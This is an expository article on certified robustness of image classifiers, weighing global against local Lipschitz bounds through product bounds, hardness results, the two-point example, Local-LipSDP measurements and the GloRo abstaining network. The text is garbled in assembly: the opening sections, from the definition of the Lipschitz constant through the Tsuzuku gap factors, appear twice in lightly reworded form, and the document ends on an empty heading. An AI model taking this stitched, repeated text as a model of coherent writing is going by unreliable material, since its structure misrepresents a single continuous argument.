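# The capacity cost of global Lipschitz constraints compared with smoothness near the data

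## What a Lipschitz bound promises, everywhere and near a point

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity to small changes in the input. A classifier with a low constant cannot switch abruptly from one answer to another, so researchers who want robust classifiers often train them to keep the constant low. They can impose this limit on every possible input or only around inputs that resemble the data. Limiting the constant everywhere is simpler to check and takes less computation, but it also forces the network to be smooth where no data falls. Researchers disagree about whether this takes away capacity the network needs elsewhere.

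### Small changes that flip a prediction

An image classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For many trained networks, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can give a different class the highest score. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Random noise of the same size seldom changes the prediction, but a deliberate search needs little computation to find a direction that does.

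*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), reports measurements for an ordinary network called ResNet-56 on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The predicted class scored 10.2 higher than the next highest class, a difference called the margin. The margin fell to zero once the image had moved about 0.07 in Euclidean distance, measured over all the pixel values together. We cannot judge robustness from the margin without also knowing how fast it can shrink.

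Many defences rest on experiment alone. In the best known, adversarial training, users train the network on perturbed images and then test it against known attacks. Many other defences passed such tests but failed against stronger attacks. A certified defence returns a proof with each prediction that no perturbation below a stated size can change it.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which some papers call VRA or CRA, is the percentage that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no change to the input within a chosen distance, the robustness radius, alters the prediction. The definition requires correctness because a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness, since the network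 may withstand every change within that radius without anyone being able to prove it.

### Two constants from one formula

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, define both kinds of constant at once. For a function f and a set of inputs X,

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs u ≠ v in X.

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and "sup" is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. L(f, X) is the global Lipschitz constant when X is the whole input space, and the local Lipschitz constant at x when X is the ball of radius ε around an input x.

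For a function with a single output, one can read the Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope anywhere in the set. The local constant depends on both the point and the radius of the ball around it. It never decreases as the radius grows, and it never exceeds the global constant.

### From a slope to a guarantee

Take a classifier with two classes that predicts by the sign of a single score f(x), and let L be its global constant. Moving the input from x to x′ changes the score by at most L‖x′ − x‖. To alter the prediction the score has to reach zero, which is a change of at least |f(x)|. So every x′ with

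‖x′ − x‖ < |f(x)| / L

gets the same label as x, and |f(x)|/L is a certified radius. Once L is known, the certificate costs one run of the network and one division.

This argument uses only the behaviour of f inside the ball that contains x and x′, so a local constant also works. If L(x, ε) is the local constant at x with radius ε, the prediction holds throughout the ball when |f(x)| > ε · L(x, ε). *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this form. The constant now depends on ε too and is valid only inside that ball, so however small it is, it cannot certify any point farther than ε from x.

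With more than two classes, the quantity to watch is the gap between the score of the predicted class c and the score of each rival j. Let L now be the constant of the network as a whole, with all its scores taken together as one vector. An input change of length r moves that vector by at most Lr. The worst movement of that length lowers the score of c and raises the score of j by Lr/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2 · Lr. (Put in vectors, the gap is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has +1 at c and −1 at j, and that vector has length √2.) The certified radius is therefore

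margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it. During training, they add √2 · L times the desired radius to every score except the correct class's, so the correct class must lead by more than that amount to still have the highest score when the loss is computed. They also give a variant that bounds each difference of scores directly and avoids the general factor √2.

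On the CIFAR-10 photograph described above, Brau and colleagues also tested a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its certified radius was about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's prediction had already changed.

### What anyone can compute

All of this needs a value for L, and the usual one is the product bound. A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches anything. For a network with K linear layers this gives

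L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

Spectral norms are easy to estimate. The standard method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation during training as one extra example in each batch. After training, the same bound applies to every input. A local bound has to be computed separately for each input, and Leino and colleagues add that the memory it needs grows with the number of inputs in a batch. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

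The product bound can lie far above the true constant, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same direction. Computing the constant exactly would avoid this gap, but Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

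Estimating the Lipschitz constant is also hard, even over a restricted set of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, studied this local constant with distance measured by either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest one. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of the exact problem for two-layer networks to all ℓp distances, including Euclidean distance, and notes that for three layers it is NP-hard to approximate the constant within any factor.

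Jordan and Dimakis do give an exact algorithm, which solves the problem as a mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). Its running time is exponential in the worst case, and they do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. These results all concern worst-case networks. A network trained with a penalty on a loose bound may be much easier to analyze, and certified training relies on this.

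### The function and the bound on it

In practice, both "global" and "local" certificates for a network of any size are computed from a bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the true robust radius may be larger than the certified one. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a certificate can fall short. The bound may be far above the true constant, and even the true constant is a worst case, which may overstate how sharply the network's output changes around the input in question.

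Tsuzuku and colleagues put the relevant quantities in order (the √2 is left out here):

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

They then estimated the three gaps for a network trained in the ordinary way as factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, respectively. If these figures are right, nearly all of the total gap came from the computed bound and very little from requiring a global constant. I would not rely heavily on the 1.13, though.

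## What a Lipschitz bound promises, everywhere and near a point

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. A classifier with a low constant cannot switch abruptly from one answer to another, so researchers who want robust classifiers often train them to keep the constant low. They can impose the limit on every possible input or only around inputs that resemble the data. Limiting the constant everywhere takes less computation and is simpler to check, but it also forces the network to be smooth where no data falls. Researchers disagree about whether this takes away capacity the network needs elsewhere.

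### Small changes that flip a prediction

An image classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In many trained networks, a change to the image too small for a person to notice can give a different class the highest score. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the prediction, but a deliberate search needs little computation to find a direction that does.

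Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, tested an ordinary network, ResNet-56, on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score, was 10.2. It fell to zero once the image had moved a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, measured over all the pixel values together. Even a large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless we also know how fast it can shrink as the image changes.

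Many defences are supported only by experiments. The best known is adversarial training, whose users train the network on perturbed images and then test it against the attacks they know. Many other defences passed similar tests but failed against stronger attacks developed later. A certified defence proves, for each prediction, that no perturbation below a stated size can change it.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which some papers call VRA or CRA, is the percentage that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a chosen distance, the robustness radius, alters the prediction. The definition requires a correct classification because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness,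 since the network may withstand every small change to an input even when no one can prove it.

### Two constants from one formula

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, define both kinds of constant at once. For a function f and a set of inputs X,

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs u ≠ v in X.

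Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. L(f, X) is the global Lipschitz constant when X is the whole input space, and the local Lipschitz constant at x when X is the ball of radius ε around an input x.

For a function with a single output, one can read the constant as the steepest slope anywhere in the set. The local constant depends on the point and the radius of the ball around it. It never decreases as the ball grows, and it never exceeds the global constant.

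### From a slope to a guarantee

Take a classifier with two classes that predicts by the sign of a single score f(x), and let L be its global constant. Moving the input from x to x′ changes the score by at most L‖x′ − x‖. To alter the prediction the score has to reach zero, which is a change of at least |f(x)|. So every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ < |f(x)| / L

gets the same label as x, and |f(x)|/L is a certified radius. Given L, the certificate costs one run of the network and one division.

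This argument uses the behaviour of f only inside the ball that contains x and x′, so a local constant L(x, ε), defined on the ball of radius ε around x, also works. The prediction stays the same throughout the ball if |f(x)| > ε · L(x, ε), which is the form that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) use in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The radius now both multiplies the constant and limits where it is valid, so even a very small local constant cannot certify predictions at points farther than ε from x.

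With more than two classes, the quantity to watch is the gap between the score of the predicted class c and the score of each rival j. Let L now be the constant of the network as a whole, with all its scores taken together as one vector. An input change of length r moves that vector by at most Lr. The worst movement of that length lowers the score of c and raises the score of j by Lr/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2 · Lr. (Put in vectors, the gap is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has +1 at c and −1 at j, and that vector has length √2.) The certified radius is therefore

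margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this and builds a training method on it. During training, the method adds √2 · L times the desired radius to every score except that of the correct class. The correct class then has the highest score in the loss only if its original score leads every other by more than that amount.

Brau and colleagues tested a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. Its certified radius was about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's prediction changed.

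### What anyone can compute

All of this needs a value for L, and the usual one is the product bound. A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches anything. For a network with K linear layers this gives

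L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

Spectral norms are easy to estimate. The standard method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation to training as one extra example in each batch. After training, the bound is a single number that applies to every input. A local bound has to be computed separately for each input, and Leino and colleagues add that the memory it needs grows with the size of the batch. Brau and colleagues point out that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

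The product bound can lie far above the true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

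The Lipschitz constant remains hard to compute even if we accept an approximation or consider only a restricted set of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured distance by either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest one. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the local constant even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of the exact two-layer problem to all ℓp distances, including Euclidean distance, and notes that for three layers it is NP-hard to approximate the constant within any factor.

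Jordan and Dimakis do give an exact algorithm, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). Its running time is exponential in the worst case, and they do not expect it to scale to the largest image classifiers. All these hardness results concern worst-case networks. A network trained with a penalty on a loose bound may be a much easier case, and certified training relies on this.

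### The function and the bound on it

In practice, then, a "global" or "local" certificate for a large network is calculated from an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the function may be robust over a larger radius than the certificate shows. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why a certificate can fall short. The bound may be far above the true constant, and even the true constant is a worst case that may overstate how sharply the network's output changes near a given input.

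Tsuzuku and colleagues put the relevant quantities in order. Up to the constant factor √2,

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

They then estimated the three gaps for a network trained in the ordinary way and got factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. If these figures are right, nearly all of the total gap came from the computed bound, and very little from using a global constant. The 1.13 is uncertain, though, because Tsuzuku's group estimated both true constants from the largest gradients they could find, and a search can easily miss a steep place far from the data. Any such miss makes the second gap look too small and the first too large.

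An earlier comparison was more favourable to local constants. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) reports guarantees up to eight times better with local constants than with the global one, on networks with one hidden layer. But the local figures also came from a bound, so the factor of eight reflects both the shape of the function and the quality of the estimates.

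### Two points on a line

A one-dimensional example avoids the estimation problem. It has two data points, −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class.

The first classifier is f(x) = clip(10x, −1, 1), which multiplies the input by 10 and cuts the result off at −1 and 1. It has slope 10 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 and is flat everywhere else. Its global constant is 10 and f(1) = 1, so the global certificate at x = 1 is 0.1. The ball of radius 0.9 around x = 1 runs from 0.1 to 1.9, and f does not change on it, so the local constant is 0 and the local certificate is 0.9. With any larger ball, the local constant jumps to 10 and the test fails. The label changes at x = 0, a distance of 1 from x = 1.

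The second classifier, f(x) = x, makes the same predictions as the first on every input. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 everywhere, so the global certificate at x = 1 is 1, the full distance to the boundary.

These two functions illustrate the dispute. For the first, the local certificate is nine times larger than the global one, so judging the classifier by its global constant alone would badly underrate it. For the second, using a local constant doesn't improve the certificate. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) contains a more extreme version of the first function, a sudden step halfway between two points, which has infinite slope at the step and zero slope near either point.

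Bounds can be loose even for the clipped function. A ReLU network can produce it as ReLU(10x + 1) − ReLU(10x − 1) − 1. The spectral norms of the network's two layers are 10√2 and √2, so their product gives a Lipschitz bound of 20, twice the true constant, and the certificate at x = 1 drops from 0.1 to 0.05.

"Capacity" here means what a network of a given size can represent, and theorems measure size in different units. Some count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same small network has seven of them. Some count neurons, of which it has two. Others count linear pieces, the regions on which a ReLU network is exactly linear, and it has three. These counts need not rise together, since a deep network can have far more pieces than neurons, and a lower bound on one may imply little about another. The function f(x) = x needs one piece and no ReLU neurons, so in this example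 the globally smooth classifier is also the smaller one. But two points on a line are an easy case, and with thousands of points in many dimensions, a function that slopes as gently as possible everywhere may need many more pieces than one that is merely flat near each point.

Researchers have taken three positions on whether a global bound reduces a network's capacity. Huang and colleagues hold that it does, because a bound covering inputs far from the data regularizes the network too heavily. A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, supports this view by showing that smoothness near the data is enough when the classes lie apart. Leino and colleagues proved that if local constants certify a finite set of points on one classifier, the global constant certifies the same points with the same predictions on some other classifier, so in principle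 nothing is lost. Huster and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, blame the current methods of bounding and optimizing the constant, which in their view leave networks unable to fit even the training data with good certificates.

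## The case that a global bound wastes capacity away from the data

A global Lipschitz bound covers every pair of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10, an input is any list of 3,072 pixel values, and almost all such lists look like static. Nobody will submit static for classification, so it does no harm if the prediction on it flips. Huang and colleagues argue that covering these inputs still reduces a network's capacity, because a bound that must hold even for inputs far from one another is loose, and training under it regularizes the network heavily. They blame this for certified training's lower clean accuracy compared with ordinary and adversarial training.

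Distant inputs matter because every certificate uses the same constant L, which is set by the function's steepest point anywhere in the input space. If that point lies among images of static, it shortens the certified radius of every photograph. Training can flatten the region around it or raise the photographs' margins, but raising the margins usually makes the function steeper somewhere else. Both changes alter weights that also shape the function on real images. The product bound makes this worse because it uses the most that each layer can stretch any direction, even if no image produces a signal along that direction.

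A global bound also restricts the function between classes. Suppose two photographs with different labels lie 10 units apart and the robustness radius is 1. Robustness requires a constant label within 1 unit of each, which leaves 8 units in between where the function can do anything. A local constraint lets the function switch classes anywhere in that stretch, however abruptly, while under a global constraint the function must change gradually. A network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces, and on this view the pieces used for gentle slopes across empty space can't be used to tell difficult images apart.

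In *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) turned to local smoothness because globally Lipschitz classifiers seemed to be either "not rich enough to fit the data accurately" or badly optimized, and in both cases the restriction looked too severe. The group relied on other people's experiments and did not say whether the problem lay in what the networks can represent or in what training finds. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a later version of the same work, they say only that the best current methods for training such networks do not produce very expressive functions.

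### How far apart the classes lie

Smoothness near the data can help only if images with different labels are not almost identical. The group tested this on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). For each training and test image, they ran an exact search for the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

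The separation is the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. Half the separation is the largest radius at which balls around points with different labels do not overlap. The robustness ratio ρ is the robustness radius divided by half the separation, so at ρ = 1 the closest balls touch. The last column of the table below gives ρ for the training images.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | ρ |
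|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

These measurements exclude a few images. SVHN contains one image that appears under more than one label and another that is mostly noise, and its figure of 0.094 holds after three of its 73,257 images are removed. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images. Apart from these, the classes are well separated at the attack radii used in experiments, with the smallest margin in SVHN.

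These distances are measured between samples, so the smallest can only shrink as more images are added. The group concede this but argue that very close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They also cite other researchers' optimal transport estimates, which put the lower bound on any classifier's robust error at zero for standard datasets and typical radii.

The choice of distance matters more for certified training, which mostly uses Euclidean distance. A common Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a separation of more than 0.282. Euclidean distance is never smaller than the largest pixel difference, so the table implies a Euclidean separation of at least 0.212, which is too low to meet that requirement. The actual separation is probably much larger, because two different photographs differ in many pixels, but it would have to be measured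 separately.

### A classifier that is smooth near the data

The theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* starts from this separation. Let the data have C classes, let Xᵢ be the set of all inputs that can occur with label i, and suppose that any two points from different classes lie at least 2r apart. Then there is a function f with C outputs such that

- within distance r of each data point, no output of f differs from its value at that point by more than 1/r times the distance moved, and
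- the classifier that picks the class with the smallest output gives the correct label at every data point and throughout the ball of radius r around it.

The proof writes the function down:

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r,

where dist(x, Xᵢ) is the distance from x to the nearest member of class i. Take a data point x with label y. Its own output f_y(x) is 0, because x belongs to the class, and every other output is at least 2r/r = 2. Now move x by at most r. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any set changes by no more than the distance moved, so each output changes by at most 1. The correct output is then at most 1 and every other is at least 1, so the label holds (a tie is possible only at the very edge of the ball). With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the label:

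f(x) = (dist(x, X₊ᶜ) − dist(x, X₊)) / 2r,

where X₊ is the positive class and X₊ᶜ here stands for the negative one.

The group meant this theorem to address a different dispute. Earlier researchers had suggested that robustness must reduce accuracy, and supported this with an example in which the two classes overlap. The theorem shows that robustness need not reduce accuracy when the classes are separated.

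The theorem is much weaker evidence against global bounds, because it gives no example of a dataset on which a global constraint fails. The function f used to prove that local smoothness suffices is also globally smooth, with the same constant. The triangle inequality holds for any two inputs, so each output of f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r over the whole input space. On the two points −1 and +1 from the earlier example, r is 1 and the two-class formula gives clip(x, −1, 1), whose slope never exceeds 1. More generally, the two-class score has absolute value at least 1 at every data point, so the global certificate |f(x)|/L is at least r, the full radius that the separation allows.

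It also does not address the size of the network. Evaluating f requires the distance to every input that could ever occur in each class, far more inputs than any training set supplies. Proof-of-concept networks did achieve high accuracy and robustness on some of the four datasets, so neural networks can implement such classifiers, but it remains open how much larger a network must be to be smooth everywhere.

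### Robust networks with large norms

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Dong Huang (not the Huang of the capacity argument) ask whether a robust network needs small norms at all. They argue that the usual case for small norms fails at two steps. That case holds that large layer norms give a large global Lipschitz constant, that a large global constant gives large local constants near the data, and that large local constants let a small perturbation change the prediction.

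First, a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the layer norms do not determine the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, a network can multiply its input by a large number a, apply ReLU, multiply by −a, apply ReLU again and multiply by a. The second ReLU never receives a positive number, so the output is always 0.

Second, a large global Lipschitz constant does not imply large local constants near the data. If the classes lie more than twice the robustness radius apart, then for any number there is a network that classifies every data point robustly and has a global Lipschitz constant above that number. The network is steep where there is no data. In the two-point example, clip(kx, −1, 1) does this for any large k. This result is stronger than the theorem about distances in one respect, because it applies to actual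 neural networks with almost any activation function. Like that theorem, it puts no limit on their size.

Liang and Huang then tested norms in practice by training four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF). They shrank the layer norms with weight decay, singular value clipping, or one of two forms of norm decay, a penalty they devised. They then attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. None of the networks had any real robustness to pixel changes of 4/255 or 8/255, so they compared them at 1/255.

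At each method's strongest setting, regularization lowered robust accuracy in all sixteen combinations of network and method. For ResNet-18, one form of norm decay reduced robust accuracy from 37.0% to 20.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 93.0%. Milder settings gave mixed results, and moderate clipping raised the same network's robust accuracy to 43.2%. When the four architectures were trained with three kinds of adversarial training, the robust versions had layer norms at least as large as those of the ordinary versions. The paper's conjectured explanation is that a network with constrained weights has to sacrifice smoothness near the data to keep its accuracy.

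This is good evidence that robustness against attacks doesn't require small norms, and that shrinking the norms is a poor way to achieve it. But robustness depends on the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, and none of these penalties includes the margin. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the weights of one layer halves both the margins and the product bound, so every prediction and certified radius stays the same. ResNet-18 also normalizes the output of each convolution, which largely cancels a uniform rescaling of that convolution's weights. Certified training has a different objective, which penalizes a network when its margin is too small for its bound.

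Another of their comparisons is harder to accept. They attacked a published network built from orthogonal convolutions, which never stretch Euclidean distances. Its robust accuracy was 8.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. But changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than twelve times the common certified radius of 36/255. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well the constraint works at the distances people use it for.

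The capacity argument has been illustrated with the function 1/x on the interval from 0.5 to 1. Its slope is as steep as 4 there, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit it well. The target falls by 1 over the interval and such a function can fall by at most 0.5, which forces an error of at least 0.25 at one end. However, the target is steep where the data lies, so a constraint of 1 applied only near the data would also prevent a good fit. The example therefore shows that smoothness constraints can limit capacity, but not that global constraints limit it more than local ones. A classifier also has more freedom than this, since it only needs to give the correct class the highest score.

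### Gaps measured on trained networks

The most direct support for the argument comes from computing local and global Lipschitz bounds for the same network. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) does this with a method called Local-LipSDP. The method first bounds the values each neuron can receive while the network's input stays within a given region, then uses those bounds to limit the slopes its activation function can have. For example, a ReLU whose input stays negative has slope 0 throughout the region. The method then solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem over matrices, to find the smallest Lipschitz bound it can prove from those slopes. Over the whole input space, every ReLU can have slope 0 or 1, and the same program gives a global bound when it allows both slopes.

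Their network was a ReLU classifier for MNIST with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, trained for robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.05. On one test image, the local bound was 6.75 and certified a radius of 0.0589, measured as the largest change to any pixel, which exceeds the 0.05 used in training. The global bound was 14.38 and certified a radius of 0.0277, which is 53% smaller and little more than half the training radius. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because both bounds come from the same kind of calculation, but it uses only one image.

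Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split a similar program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so that it runs on deep networks. They too used MNIST, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and during training they penalized large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They computed local bounds for 20 images at eight Euclidean radii from 1/2 down to 1/256. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from the product bound, a trivial global bound of 236.4. That factor therefore combines the benefit of using local bounds with the benefit of a better calculation.

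The gap between global and local bounds can be extreme in deep networks. For a random, untrained network with 30 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani found a global product bound of about 3 × 10¹⁰. In a small enough ball, their local bound was close to the network's slope at the ball's centre, 0.0015. They add that for large regions the local bound approaches the global constant and is no longer worth the extra computation.

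In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on larger image classifiers, trained on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They used two architectures: ResNet-110, an ordinary deep network, and LiResNet, which was designed to keep the product bound small. They estimated the local constant within a Euclidean radius of 0.15 by gradient ascent, searching for the steepest change they could find.

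| Noise σ in training | ResNet-110, local estimate | ResNet-110, product bound | LiResNet, local estimate | LiResNet, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 22 | 37 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² | 11 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 4.8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | not given | not given |

The product bound for ResNet-110 is useless as a certificate. Noise made the network about 60 times smoother near the data, but the bound does not reflect this. The local figures are not certificates either, because they come from a search and may be too low. Such an underestimate could hardly explain a factor of a hundred million. For LiResNet, it would mean that the global and local constants are even closer than they appear.

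### From a pessimistic bound to lost accuracy

The ResNet-110 figures show how badly a global bound can describe a network whose training loss did not include the product bound. The capacity argument, however, is about the network that training would have produced with the bound in the loss. Leino and colleagues make this objection, while granting that global bounds on typical networks are prohibitively large and that local ones may be much smaller. A loss that includes the global bound discourages any steepness the classifier does not need, and this may even out the slopes until the global and local constants are nearly the same.

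The LiResNet columns fit that expectation, with product bounds between 1.1 and 1.7 times the local estimates. This does not settle the matter in favour of global bounds, because the two constants would also be close if training had flattened the network everywhere and ruined its accuracy. Nor does a large gap show that a global constraint would have reduced accuracy.

The drop in clean accuracy that Huang and colleagues point to is also hard to attribute. Adversarial training places no global bound on a network, yet in the experiments of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. Some of the loss in certified training may therefore come from the robustness requirement itself. Isolating the effect of the global bound would require training the same architecture with a global and with a local bound and comparing accuracy at the same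 certified radius. Huang and colleagues went on to do this with their own local bound, but a better result for the local bound could come from a tighter calculation rather than from letting the network change faster away from the data. Separating these two explanations would require counting the parameters that each kind of smoothness needs.

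## The case that a global bound loses nothing in principle

A global Lipschitz constraint rules out more functions than a local one, but a classifier needs only one function that gives the right labels with enough margin. Leino and colleagues proved that such a function exists whenever local constants suffice, and they built a training method that uses only global bounds. On their account, certified training loses accuracy because of the networks people use and how they bound and train them, not because the function must be smooth everywhere.

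### A network that can decline to answer

Their GloRo network (from "globally robust") adds one output to an ordinary classifier. Suppose the classifier gives class i the score yᵢ and predicts class j, and let Lᵢ be a bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the i-th score. The extra output, written ⊥, has the score

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Lᵢ + Lⱼ)ε].

An input change of length ε can raise the score of another class i by at most Lᵢε and lower the score of the predicted class j by at most Lⱼε. If yⱼ exceeds y_⊥, no such change can make another class score higher than j, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise ⊥ has the highest score and the network abstains. A tighter version replaces Lᵢ + Lⱼ with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores.

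When the test uses radius ε/2, two inputs at most ε apart cannot receive different class labels, though one or both may receive ⊥. If their class labels differed, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need both labels. A band of ⊥ at least ε wide therefore separates the classes, and training should place it where there are no images.

During training ⊥ is never the correct label, so the usual cross-entropy loss penalizes a prediction that is wrong or lacks a certificate. The bounds depend on the weights, which means that training can reduce the loss either by widening margins or by lowering the product bound. The group got better results from a loss with two terms:

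cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

Here f̄ is the network with the extra output, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers. The second is small when the margin is so large that adding ⊥ hardly changes the probabilities. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, a GloRo network with eight layers reached 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 85.7% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. BCP, an earlier method that trains with local Lipschitz bounds, reached 65.7% clean and 51.3% certified accuracy. Running certification on the whole test set took 0.4 seconds for the GloRo network and 5.8 seconds for BCP.

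The comparison with BCP involves different activation functions as well as global and local bounds. The GloRo networks used MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values, while BCP's analysis is specific to ReLU. With ReLU, GloRo's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.0%, about the same as BCP's. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, GloRo with ReLU reached 15.6% and BCP reached 20.1%. These Tiny ImageNet figures, which Leino and colleagues themselves report, contradict their claim that GloRo matches or outperforms BCP even with ReLU.

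### Turning local certificates into a global one

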